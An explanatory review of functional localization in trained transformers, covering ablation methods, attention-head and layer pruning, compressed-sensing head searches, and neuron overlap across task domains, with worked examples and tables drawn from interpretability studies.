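# Functional localization in trained transformers: how much there is, and what it means for monitoring

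## What it means for a function to be localized

Functional localization is the degree to which a small, identifiable part of a system performs one of the system's functions. The idea is an old one in brain research, where an injury in a particular place can leave a person unable to recognize faces but with the rest of their sight mostly intact. Researchers now study localization in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They ask whether a small part of the network or the whole network does the work when a model adds two numbers or picks a verb to agree with its subject. The answer matters for safety because anyone monitoring a model through its internal activity has to know where to watch and whether one place is enough.

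Published answers differ a lot, and much of the disagreement comes from the word "localized", which covers several claims that need different tests.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token, and each of the model's layers in turn adds to it.

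Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted mix of content from the tokens so far and adding the result to the stream at the current position. The MLP block works on each position separately. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called neurons, from the stream and adds a weighted sum of them back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Because heads and MLP blocks only add to the stream, a head in layer 2 can directly affect a neuron in layer 20.

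"Component" means any of these built-in parts, whether a head, a neuron, an MLP block or a whole layer. Some models also have experts, which are alternative MLP blocks of which only a few run on any one token. Models have far more of some types of component than others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, which have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

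### Breaking a part to see what it does

The standard way to learn what a component does is ablation, which means replacing its output with something uninformative while the model runs and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of texts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another, randomly drawn input.

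A head's output on a given text is its average output plus a deviation from that average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Mean and resample ablation therefore delete what varies across the reference texts and keep what is constant. If every reference text is an addition problem, the information "this is an addition problem" survives. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, count this as an advantage because it lets a researcher isolate a narrow task and leave generic grammar processing alone. They prefer these methods to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and can push later components into states far from their usual ones. Those components may then fail because their input is unusual, even if they did not depend on what the ablated part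 supplied.

The choice between zero and mean ablation can change how much of the model appears to be needed for a task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a stripped-down submodel had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation. Mean ablation can make different components look almost equally important. In *Thinking Sparks!*, it cut a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50 for each of two different groups of heads, so the results barely distinguished the groups. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. When Bair and colleagues (2026) ablated five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, performance on a set of school math problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation.

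Even setting a head to zero is easy to get wrong. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplies them by one matrix, which mixes them, before adding the result to the residual stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removed part of every head's output. For the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the importance scores from this method had almost no correlation (0.057) with Huang's correctly measured scores, and the two top-five lists had no head in common.

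### Four claims under one word

Representational localization means that someone can read a piece of information from a small part of the network. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal activations. Causal localization means that intervening on a small part changes one behaviour and leaves others intact. Editable localization means that someone can change a piece of knowledge by altering a small set of weights, without side effects. Structural modularity means that the network's units are wired into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. A researcher can test for it without running the model on any task.

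The causal claim is that a part is both necessary, meaning the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient, meaning the behaviour survives with that part alone. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, tested necessity and sufficiency separately for six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that raise the probability of words starting with a vowel after the article "an". They measured damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 from the model's normal predictions, while zeroing six random neurons did almost nothing. They then kept the six, along with four general-purpose neurons (ones that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts), and zeroed the rest of the 86,016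 MLP neurons in the same six layers. The median divergence was 0.053. So the group is necessary, and it is close to sufficient within those layers, though all the attention heads and all the other layers were still running.

What happens to the individual neurons is stranger. With the rest of those layers' MLP neurons still off, on prompts where the group had passed both tests, removing any single member left the mean divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about where it was with all six in place. Someone who ablated the members one at a time would have concluded that none of them matters. Necessity of a group does not pass down to its members, and a null result for a single neuron says little about the group. (Parts outside a group can also make up for its loss, an effect known as self-repair.)

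Being able to read information from a place in a model does not show that the model uses it there. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for the single neurons that respond most selectively to a concept such as Paris. When they clamped such a neuron on, the output got worse and the concept did not appear.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives a harder case, where the evidence that one head stores which operation to perform looks complete until its activation is copied into another prompt. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablating five heads damaged arithmetic on clock times, and probes could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. When Quirke copied that head's activation from an addition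 prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But a control copy from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised it more, by 1.338. The head carried broad context from one prompt to the other, and no specific instruction to add.

Showing that a component is causally important for a task also does not show that it can be edited without side effects. If twenty other tasks depend on the same component, changing its weights will affect them too, and Li and Subramani warn of this for methods that rewrite whole weight matrices. Nor does a successful edit show that the edited component was causally important, because a change near the output can overwrite a model's answer to a question without altering the components several layers earlier that looked up the old answer.

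A network's wiring can be perfectly modular without any of its functions being localized. An example is a network that averages the outputs of two unconnected halves, both trained on every task. Conversely, six neurons in six different layers can form a causal group without forming a cluster in the connections.

### What a claim has to state

The claim "arithmetic is localized in this model" can be true or false only once it specifies the type of unit (heads, neurons or layers), the number of units allowed, a set of task data and a measure of damage.

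A function can look localized when measured with one unit but not with another. For each of six tasks, Li and Subramani identified the parts of the model that were most often important across a thousand examples. They ablated that set, then the other five tasks' sets, and compared the losses in accuracy. With heads and MLP blocks as units, ablating a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's set, depending on how they scored importance. With neurons as units, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points for the same models and tasks. Neurons may not be the best unit either, since models may represent more features than they have neurons, with the features overlapping (superposition).

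Changing the budget has a more gradual effect. Shilov and colleagues allowed groups of up to 128 neurons and could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. With at most 16 neurons per group, they could do so on about 6.7%. The choice of prompts also matters. After a stock phrase like "to give you an", removing the six vowel neurons changes little, presumably because the phrase already points to "example".

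A careless study can go wrong most easily in its choice of measure. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on the arithmetic problems that Huang used as a comparison task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. A study that measured accuracy would find that ablating its chosen heads "spares" arithmetic, but ablating any other heads would give the same result. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which can still change when accuracy is at 0% or close to 100%.

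### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 80% on each of two tasks, and a researcher has two candidate sets of heads, A and B. All the numbers here are invented.

| Ablated set | Loss on task 1 (points) | Loss on task 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 40 |
| Random heads, same number and layers as A | 3 | 3 |

Selectivity is the damage to the target task minus the damage to the other tasks. For A it is 40 − 2 = 38 points. With more than one comparison task, Quirke subtracts the largest damage among them, which is stricter than subtracting the average. For the five clock-time heads, the damage was 1.875 nats (units of natural log-probability) on their own task and 0.486 on the worst-hit other task, so their selectivity was 1.389.

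The row for A does not by itself show that A does task 1, because task 1 may simply be more fragile than task 2. Task 1 might take ten steps, with a mistake in any of them ruining the answer, while task 2 is a yes-or-no question that a damaged model can still get right. In that case, ablating B might also lower the task 1 score by 45 points and the task 2 score by only three. The actual row for B rules this out, because ablating B harms task 2 and spares task 1. When ablating A harms task 1 and spares task 2, and ablating B does the reverse, the pair of results is called a double dissociation.

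Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) turn this into an index in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with negative values set to zero. For the table, it is 40 − 2 = 38 points, or 0.38. For the fragile-task version, the difference is 3 − 45 = −42 points, so the index is zero.

The random row also rules out the possibility that losing this many heads from these layers would hurt task 1 whichever heads they were. Li and Subramani build this control into their measure of necessity, which is accuracy after the random ablation minus accuracy after the targeted one, divided by accuracy when the model is intact. For A on task 1, that is (77 − 40) / 80, or about 0.46. If ablating the random heads had lowered task 1 accuracy by 38 points, necessity would have been close to zero, and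 the result would not have shown that task 1 depends on A in particular.

Comparisons with random damage sometimes support a claim of localization and sometimes undercut it. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), disabling one type of attention weight in the first 13 layers of a small Gemma model cut its responses to about a tenth of their normal length, while random damage of matched size did not change the length. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. Disturbing a random set of units matched the patients as a group just as well as disturbing units that a test had identified as language-related, so even if the resemblance is real, it is not evidence that those particular units are special.

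A part can beat a random control without being specific to its task. In Huang's study of a word-copying task, ablating the top five heads did 0.412 nats of damage, against an average of 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws did as much. But when the study compared the effect on copying with the effect on arithmetic, about 8% of random draws showed as large a difference as the top five heads, and in a larger rerun about 27% did. The heads matter, but it is unclear whether they matter for copying in particular. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where general-purpose processing would be unsurprising.

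Full double dissociations seem hard to get. Wu and colleagues looked for Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, ablated each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in both languages. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five, so the double dissociation held in five of the 17. The outcome also depended on how they chose the neurons. These results came from ranking neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. When they instead ranked neurons in nine models by how strongly they fire for each language, the Chinese effect held in seven models and the English effect also held in seven. Together, the results support the fairly modest conclusion that most of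 these models have some language-specific structure that an ablation can find.

### A question of degree

At one extreme, each function has its own part of the network, and damaging that part impairs only that function. Selectivity would be as high as the task allows, and every pair of functions would show a double dissociation. At the other extreme, every function is spread across the whole network. Damage of a given size would hurt all tasks alike, and damaging a chosen set of parts would never hurt a task more than damaging a random set of the same size.

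Trained transformers fit neither picture, and a single model can contain functions close to each. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any one member of the "an" group has little effect, but in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, Shilov and colleagues found that removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A function that looks spread out can also be compact under another description. Saha and colleagues point out that neurons can lack specialization even when the network's computation is modular. The questions are therefore how localized a given function is, in which units, and whether the answer stays the same as models grow.

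## Removing attention heads and layers

Some of the earliest evidence about localization in transformers came from pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed the attention heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time. Only eight of the 96 heads in the encoder (the half that reads the source sentence) changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing four of those improved it. When many heads were removed together, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and the early language model BERT about 40%, before performance dropped sharply.

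*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, which scores translation quality out of 100. The heads that lasted longest had recognizable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its subject. But the encoder kept training while heads were being removed, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed ones had done. The result therefore shows that ten heads can be enough after retraining, but not that the original model relied on only ten.

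A model can tolerate the loss of a part because the part is idle, contributing nothing to the task, or because it is redundant, meaning that other parts do the same work or can take it over (as in self-repair). Removing parts together can roughly distinguish these cases, while removing them one at a time cannot. If most heads in the translation model had been idle, Michel and colleagues could have deleted most of them at once without hurting performance. They could not, so many of the heads that looked dispensable were either compensating for one another or making contributions too small to notice individually.

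### Searching for the heads a task needs

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one separately takes 1,024 runs of a benchmark. A greedy search, which removes the most damaging head and then tests all the others again, takes about 5,120 runs to find five heads. Bair and colleagues, in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found five with 100 runs. For mathematics, they worked as follows:

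1. They drew 100 random sets of heads, each containing about 2% of the model's heads (around 20), and balanced the sets so that every head appeared in about two of them.
2. For each set, they zeroed those heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems.
3. They used a regression to estimate how much each head had contributed to the changes in accuracy.
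4. They zeroed the five heads with the most harmful estimated effects and ran the full benchmark.

With 1,024 unknown effects and only 100 measurements, an ordinary regression has no unique solution. Bair and colleagues used the Lasso, which looks for a solution with few nonzero effects:

$$\min_{b,\,x_1,\dots,x_N}\; \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{N}|x_j|$$

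Here *M* is the number of runs and *N* is the number of heads. The accuracy in run *i* is *yᵢ*, and *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if head *j* was off in that run and 0 if it was on. The intercept *b* stands for the accuracy of the intact model, and *xⱼ* is the effect of removing head *j*. The first term gets smaller as the fit to the measured accuracies improves. The second penalizes the sum of the effects' absolute sizes, which pushes most of the effects to exactly zero. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

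The method rests on two assumptions. The sparsity assumption is that only a few heads, *k* out of *N*, matter much for the task. If so, compressed sensing theory suggests that the number of runs needed grows in proportion to *k* log(*N*/*k*). For five heads out of 1,024, that is about 27, times some constant. The additivity assumption is that the damage from removing several heads together is about the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. The method treats any interaction between heads as noise.

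Additivity is the more worrying assumption, because redundancy violates it. Suppose two heads back each other up, so performance drops only when both are off. If each run turns off 2% of the heads, a given pair has only about a 4% chance of being off together at least once in 100 runs (100 × 0.02²), so the regression will almost always miss both heads. The search is therefore good at finding heads that have no backup, but an empty result is weak evidence against a small redundant group performing the task.

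Not estimating interactions may not have mattered much for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. ProxySPEX, a competing method that estimates them, found five heads whose removal lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, compared with 41.1 points for the simpler method with 300 runs. However, ProxySPEX searched only three layers.

### What the heads turned out to do

Zeroing the five math heads reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to about 38%, while the average on four general benchmarks fell by one point. Zeroing five random heads reduced GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points and the general average by about 1. GSM8K is easier to disrupt because it requires a written solution, while the general benchmarks are all multiple-choice or yes-or-no, but that difference cannot explain a loss of 41 points.

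Two of the five heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, account for 35 of those points. Removing heads chosen with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on bare arithmetic problems by 60 points, so the effect is not limited to word problems. Earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues had identified the same two heads and found that one tends to attend to the first number in an expression and the other to the second. The name "math heads" may therefore overstate their role, because a model that cannot retrieve the numbers will get the answer wrong wherever in the network the calculation takes place.

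This would also explain why the heads are necessary but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and zeroed most of the others, the model performed badly.

The same procedure gave mixed results for other abilities. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, removing five heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 58.4% to 46.7%, but lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's from 36% to zero. Rhyming accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.5% to 47.2%. The swearing test counted profanities in replies to twelve prompts that asked for them. In Llama-3.1-8B the count fell by 80%, and in one run removing a single head was enough for a fall of that size. The test is very small, though, and the search for heads used half of its prompts. In Qwen-2.5-14B the count fell by an average of 33% across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

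Five may also not be the right number. As a check, Bair and colleagues compared the top five math heads from their search with the top five from testing every head individually. The lists shared a third of their heads when the search used 100 runs and just over half when it used 300. For Llama-3.1-8B, they list the results of four search methods. Two heads appear in all four results for GSM8K, but only one does for each of code, swearing and rhyming. They ablated five heads partly to allow for this noise. The evidence is good for one or two important heads per task, but the others on each list depend on how the search is run.

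The searches also repeatedly found heads whose removal damaged almost every ability, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads. They found them in all three Llama models and two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing one such head in layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model repeated sentences from its own reasoning, and for every programming problem in MBPP it wrote a function that tests whether a number is prime. Swearing and rhyming hardly changed, so the term "universal" slightly overstates the damage.

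Bair and colleagues filtered out the universal heads before measuring how specific the remaining heads were. Their result therefore shows that some heads are specific to a task, but not how much each task depends on shared heads. The damage from removing the universal heads suggests that each task depends heavily on them.

### Whether larger models localize more

Bair and colleagues conclude that localization is stronger in larger models, because removing five heads lowered those models' scores by more points. But a model that starts at 33% cannot lose 40 points, so the table gives the share of its original score that each model lost, along with their results for mathematics and code.

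| Model | GSM8K, intact | Points lost | Share lost | MBPP, intact | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 69% | 32.2 | 6.9 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 62% | 46.2 | 10.4 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 52% | 58.4 | 11.7 | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 50% | 53.6 | 49.0 | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 73% | 37.6 | 34.9 | 93% |
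| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 51% | 36.0 | 36.0 | 100% |

On GSM8K, the share of the score lost falls with size in the Llama models but rises and then falls in the Qwen models. On code, it is flat across the Llama models and close to total for every Qwen model. Model family predicts the loss better than size does. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also scores far below the 7-billion one on GSM8K before any ablation, probably because of the test setup more than the model's ability. The claim has some support, because five heads make up 1% of the heads in the smallest models but 0.26% in the largest. If removing five heads loses the same share of the score in both, the ability is more concentrated in the larger model.

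In a further experiment, however, localization was clearest in the smaller models. The experiment used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, zeroing a single head reduced performance on WMDP and on the general-knowledge test MMLU to near chance. Most other abilities remained intact, including performance on other multiple-choice tests, so the head seems to serve one format of knowledge question. In Llama-3.1-8B, no search found a comparable effect, and zeroing the five most effective heads lowered scores by only a few points. Bair and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that small models share a mechanism for such questions while larger ones develop separate mechanisms for separate subjects.

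### Removing whole layers

Deleting a layer removes all its attention heads and its MLP block. The residual stream then carries the layer's input unchanged to the next layer, so removing a layer that barely alters the stream should do little harm.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer by its Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after the layer. A score near zero means the layer hardly changes the stream's direction. When they deleted the ten lowest-scoring of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers, its MMLU score fell only from 55.0 to 52.2. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for a block of consecutive layers whose input and output point in nearly the same direction. After deleting the block, they repaired some of the damage with a little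 further training.

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat and then collapsed to the level of random guessing. The collapse came after they had removed 45 to 55% of layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, and only about 20% in the Qwen models they tested. The layers they could remove with little loss of accuracy were mostly in the second half of each model, excluding the last layer.

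MMLU, however, is less sensitive to layer removal than some other tests. The same pruned models became steadily worse at predicting ordinary text, with no plateau, and their GSM8K scores began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. Later studies found abilities that were even more sensitive. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned Qwen3-8B and tested it on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Its accuracy collapsed after one layer was removed and was close to zero after 10% were removed. With two or three layers removed, giving the model more time to reason no longer improved its results, and further training on 10,000 worked solutions did not restore the benefit.

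Long solutions would fail first even if pruning did the same damage everywhere, so this pattern doesn't establish that early layers store knowledge and later ones reason, which is the view Gromov and colleagues lean toward. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps, and pruning lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%. The chance of getting all 50 right falls from 61% to 8%, while accuracy on a one-step question falls by four points.

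*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pruning damages arithmetic itself or only lets errors build up over long solutions. Models were given problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only on the first token of the answer, so errors could not build up. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy across three model families from 72.5% to 29%, and further training raised it only to 51.1%. Pruning therefore damages arithmetic itself, and compounding errors presumably reduce accuracy further on longer problems.

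The damage also depends on which layer is removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, removing single layers near the middle caused large drops in arithmetic performance, and the two heads that matter most for GSM8K are in layers 15 and 16. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layer 23 of a Qwen model mainly caused unbalanced parentheses in code. Removing any one layer had little effect on summarization.

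Removing more layers can reverse that ranking of abilities. Men and colleagues report that deleting 27% of Llama-2-7B barely changed its MMLU score (45.4 to 44.0) but cut its summarization score from 19.4 to 0.7. Shrinking the model by the same amount with a method that merges layers kept most of the summarization score (15.6) but reduced MMLU to near chance (26.5). This looks like a double dissociation, although merging and deleting are different operations. The pattern did not appear in the 13-billion-parameter version, where deletion preserved both scores better than merging did.

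### Idle layers and redundant layers

Some parts of trained models seem to be idle. Many heads put most of their attention on the marker that opens every text, which carries little information. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the heads that do this most leaves accuracy close to normal, and most of them are in the deeper layers. Near the input, attention to the marker is a less reliable sign that a head is idle. One of the universal heads in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B also attends overwhelmingly to the marker, but removing it lowered the model's score on code by 47 points.

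The evidence on layers points more towards work being spread across them. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, divided four models into groups of two layers and tested every combination of up to four or six removed groups, about 53,000 pruned models. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the least damaging combination of four groups (eight of the 32 layers) raised perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6, and removing the least damaging combination of six raised it to 84.2. Removing any four groups therefore made this model much worse at predicting text, even if its MMLU score after pruning might suggest otherwise.

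The full set of combinations also let them measure interactions. If *c*(*i*) is the increase in loss from removing group *i*, the interaction between two groups is

$$\mu(i,j) = c(i,j) - c(i) - c(j)$$

Outside a few critical groups, mostly near the input, Su and colleagues found that removing two groups together harmed performance more than the sum of removing each alone. Idle groups would show no such interaction. The effect was strongest between neighbours and almost disappeared beyond about ten layers. Nearby layers would produce this pattern if they did overlapping work and could partly compensate for each other. Compounding errors could also produce it, but the missing constant part of each removed layer's output is not the cause, because the interaction remained when Su and colleagues replaced each removed layer with its average contribution.

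Layers can also share work without duplicating it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one layer changes what later layers compute. For the next token, nearly all layers mattered, but those in the second half depended very little on each other. Layers in a shallow model best matched layers at the same relative depth in a deeper one, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. If a layer makes one of many small adjustments, removing it alone would do little visible harm, even though it does work that no other layer duplicates.

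Which layers look expendable also depends on the test. Su and colleagues repeated their search, this time replacing each run of removed layers with a fitted linear map. Without this repair, the best way to remove eight or more layers was always to scatter the cuts, but with it, the best choice was one continuous block, sometimes with a second short run. With twelve layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the repair lowered the best perplexity from 84.2 to 35.1.

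In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) compared two other tests for redundant layers, one that copies one layer's weights over another's and one that exchanges the positions of two layers. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers picked by the exchange test did several times less harm than removing those picked by the copying test, but in Llama-3.1-8B the tests did equally well. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues (2026) as finding that the layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to score them. A layer that is expendable for one purpose may therefore be needed for another.

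## Whether different tasks use different neurons

Two tasks that depend on the same layer may still use different neurons within it. To test this, researchers choose a set of neurons for each task, count how many neurons the sets share, and ablate one task's set while the model works on another task. The result depends partly on how they choose the neurons.

### Two ways to choose a task's neurons

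One method, the localizer contrast, comes from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with language models, using 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. They recorded the activation of every unit, where a unit is one of the numbers in the residual stream after a given layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the stream, so it has 131,072 units. For each unit *i* they computed Welch's *t*-statistic:

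$$t_i = \frac{\bar{a}_{i,T} - \bar{a}_{i,C}}{\sqrt{s_{i,T}^2/n_T + s_{i,C}^2/n_C}}$$

The numerator is the unit's average activation on the target texts (*T*, the sentences) minus its average on the control texts (*C*, the non-words). In the denominator, *s*² is the variance within each group and *n* is the number of texts. A large *t* means that the unit responds more strongly to sentences, by a margin that ordinary variation between texts would rarely produce. AlKhamissi and colleagues defined the model's language units as the 1% of units with the largest *t*.

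The contrast measures only how strongly a unit responds. Attribution patching also estimates how much a unit affects the output. The researcher starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and therefore have different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table" (*are*) and "The key on the table" (*is*). The score of neuron *i* on a pair is

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

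Here the two *z* terms are the neuron's activations on the original and the alternative prompt. *L* measures how strongly the model prefers the original prompt's answer to the alternative's, and the derivative is the rate at which *L* changes with the neuron's activation. The product estimates how much the preference would fall if the researcher gave the neuron the activation it has on the alternative prompt. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the derivative is 0.2, its score is 0.4. A neuron with activations of 9 and 1 but a derivative of zero scores zero, although it might rank first by difference in activation between plural and singular subjects.

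The estimate treats *L* as changing linearly, which is only roughly true for large changes. But it takes only two forward passes and one backward pass (which computes the derivatives) to score every neuron at once, even the 2.3 million MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-70B.

Attribution patching, like mean ablation, misses neurons whose activations stay constant across the prompts. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero even if the task depends heavily on it, so comparisons based on these scores may understate how many general-purpose neurons different tasks share.

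Once each task has its set of neurons, the usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index is lower than the share of neurons that two sets have in common. If two sets of 100 neurons have 50 in common, they share 50% of their neurons, but the index is 50/150, or 33%.

### Forty-six tasks in six large models

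*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. It sorted the tasks into four domains that neuroscientists associate with separate networks in the human brain: language (such as making a verb agree with its subject), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as judging whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition). Many of the tasks have not been tested directly against human brain activity, so the sorting is partly an educated guess.

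For each task, they used only prompt pairs on which the model got both versions right, and they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest total scores (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). The average Jaccard index between two tasks' sets of neurons was 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain and 3.0% when they were in different domains. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

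Both differences appeared in all six models, with no steady trend by size. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 5.9 in one 32-billion-parameter model and 4.3 in the 123-billion one. The results by domain, averaged over the models, are:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on same domain (points) | Loss on other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
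| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages are weighted towards formal reasoning, because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairings. If each domain counts equally, the same-domain loss is about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where disabling the domain's neurons did not harm social tasks significantly more than other tasks (p = 0.074).

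The losses also depend on a harsh form of ablation. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B they repeated the test with zero and mean ablation, which only remove information. The same-domain loss for formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 with zero ablation and 8.0 with mean ablation, and the loss for physical reasoning fell from 14.9 points to 3.7 and 1.8. Losses on other domains stayed below one point, so the effect was still selective. But the neurons chosen for one task can flip the answers to related tasks, and are much less often necessary for them.

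Even two tasks in the same domain typically share few of their top neurons. For sets of equal size, a Jaccard index of 12.9% means that about 23% of each set is also in the other. Across domains, the shared portion is about 6%. Two random sets of this size would share only 0.1%, so even unrelated tasks share far more top neurons than expected by chance.

The domains also become harder to tell apart as the sets grow. With the top 5% of neurons, the index was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only about 2.6% at this size. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43 points within a domain and 17 points outside it. The specialization Han and colleagues found is thus concentrated in a very small set of high-scoring neurons.

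### Whether the domains are more than shared wording

Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template. The neuron sets might therefore reflect similar text more than similar reasoning.

To check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and compared the groups with the four domains. They scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Groups based on neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best text-based grouping, which used vectors from a separate model trained to represent sentence meaning, scored 0.39, and one based on shared vocabulary scored 0.12. They also used regressions to predict neuron overlap from both text similarity and domain. Domain still mattered in every regression, but its coefficient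 was only 0.14 when they controlled for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 when they controlled for cruder measures of similarity. Similar meaning seems to explain a good part of the pattern, but not all of it.

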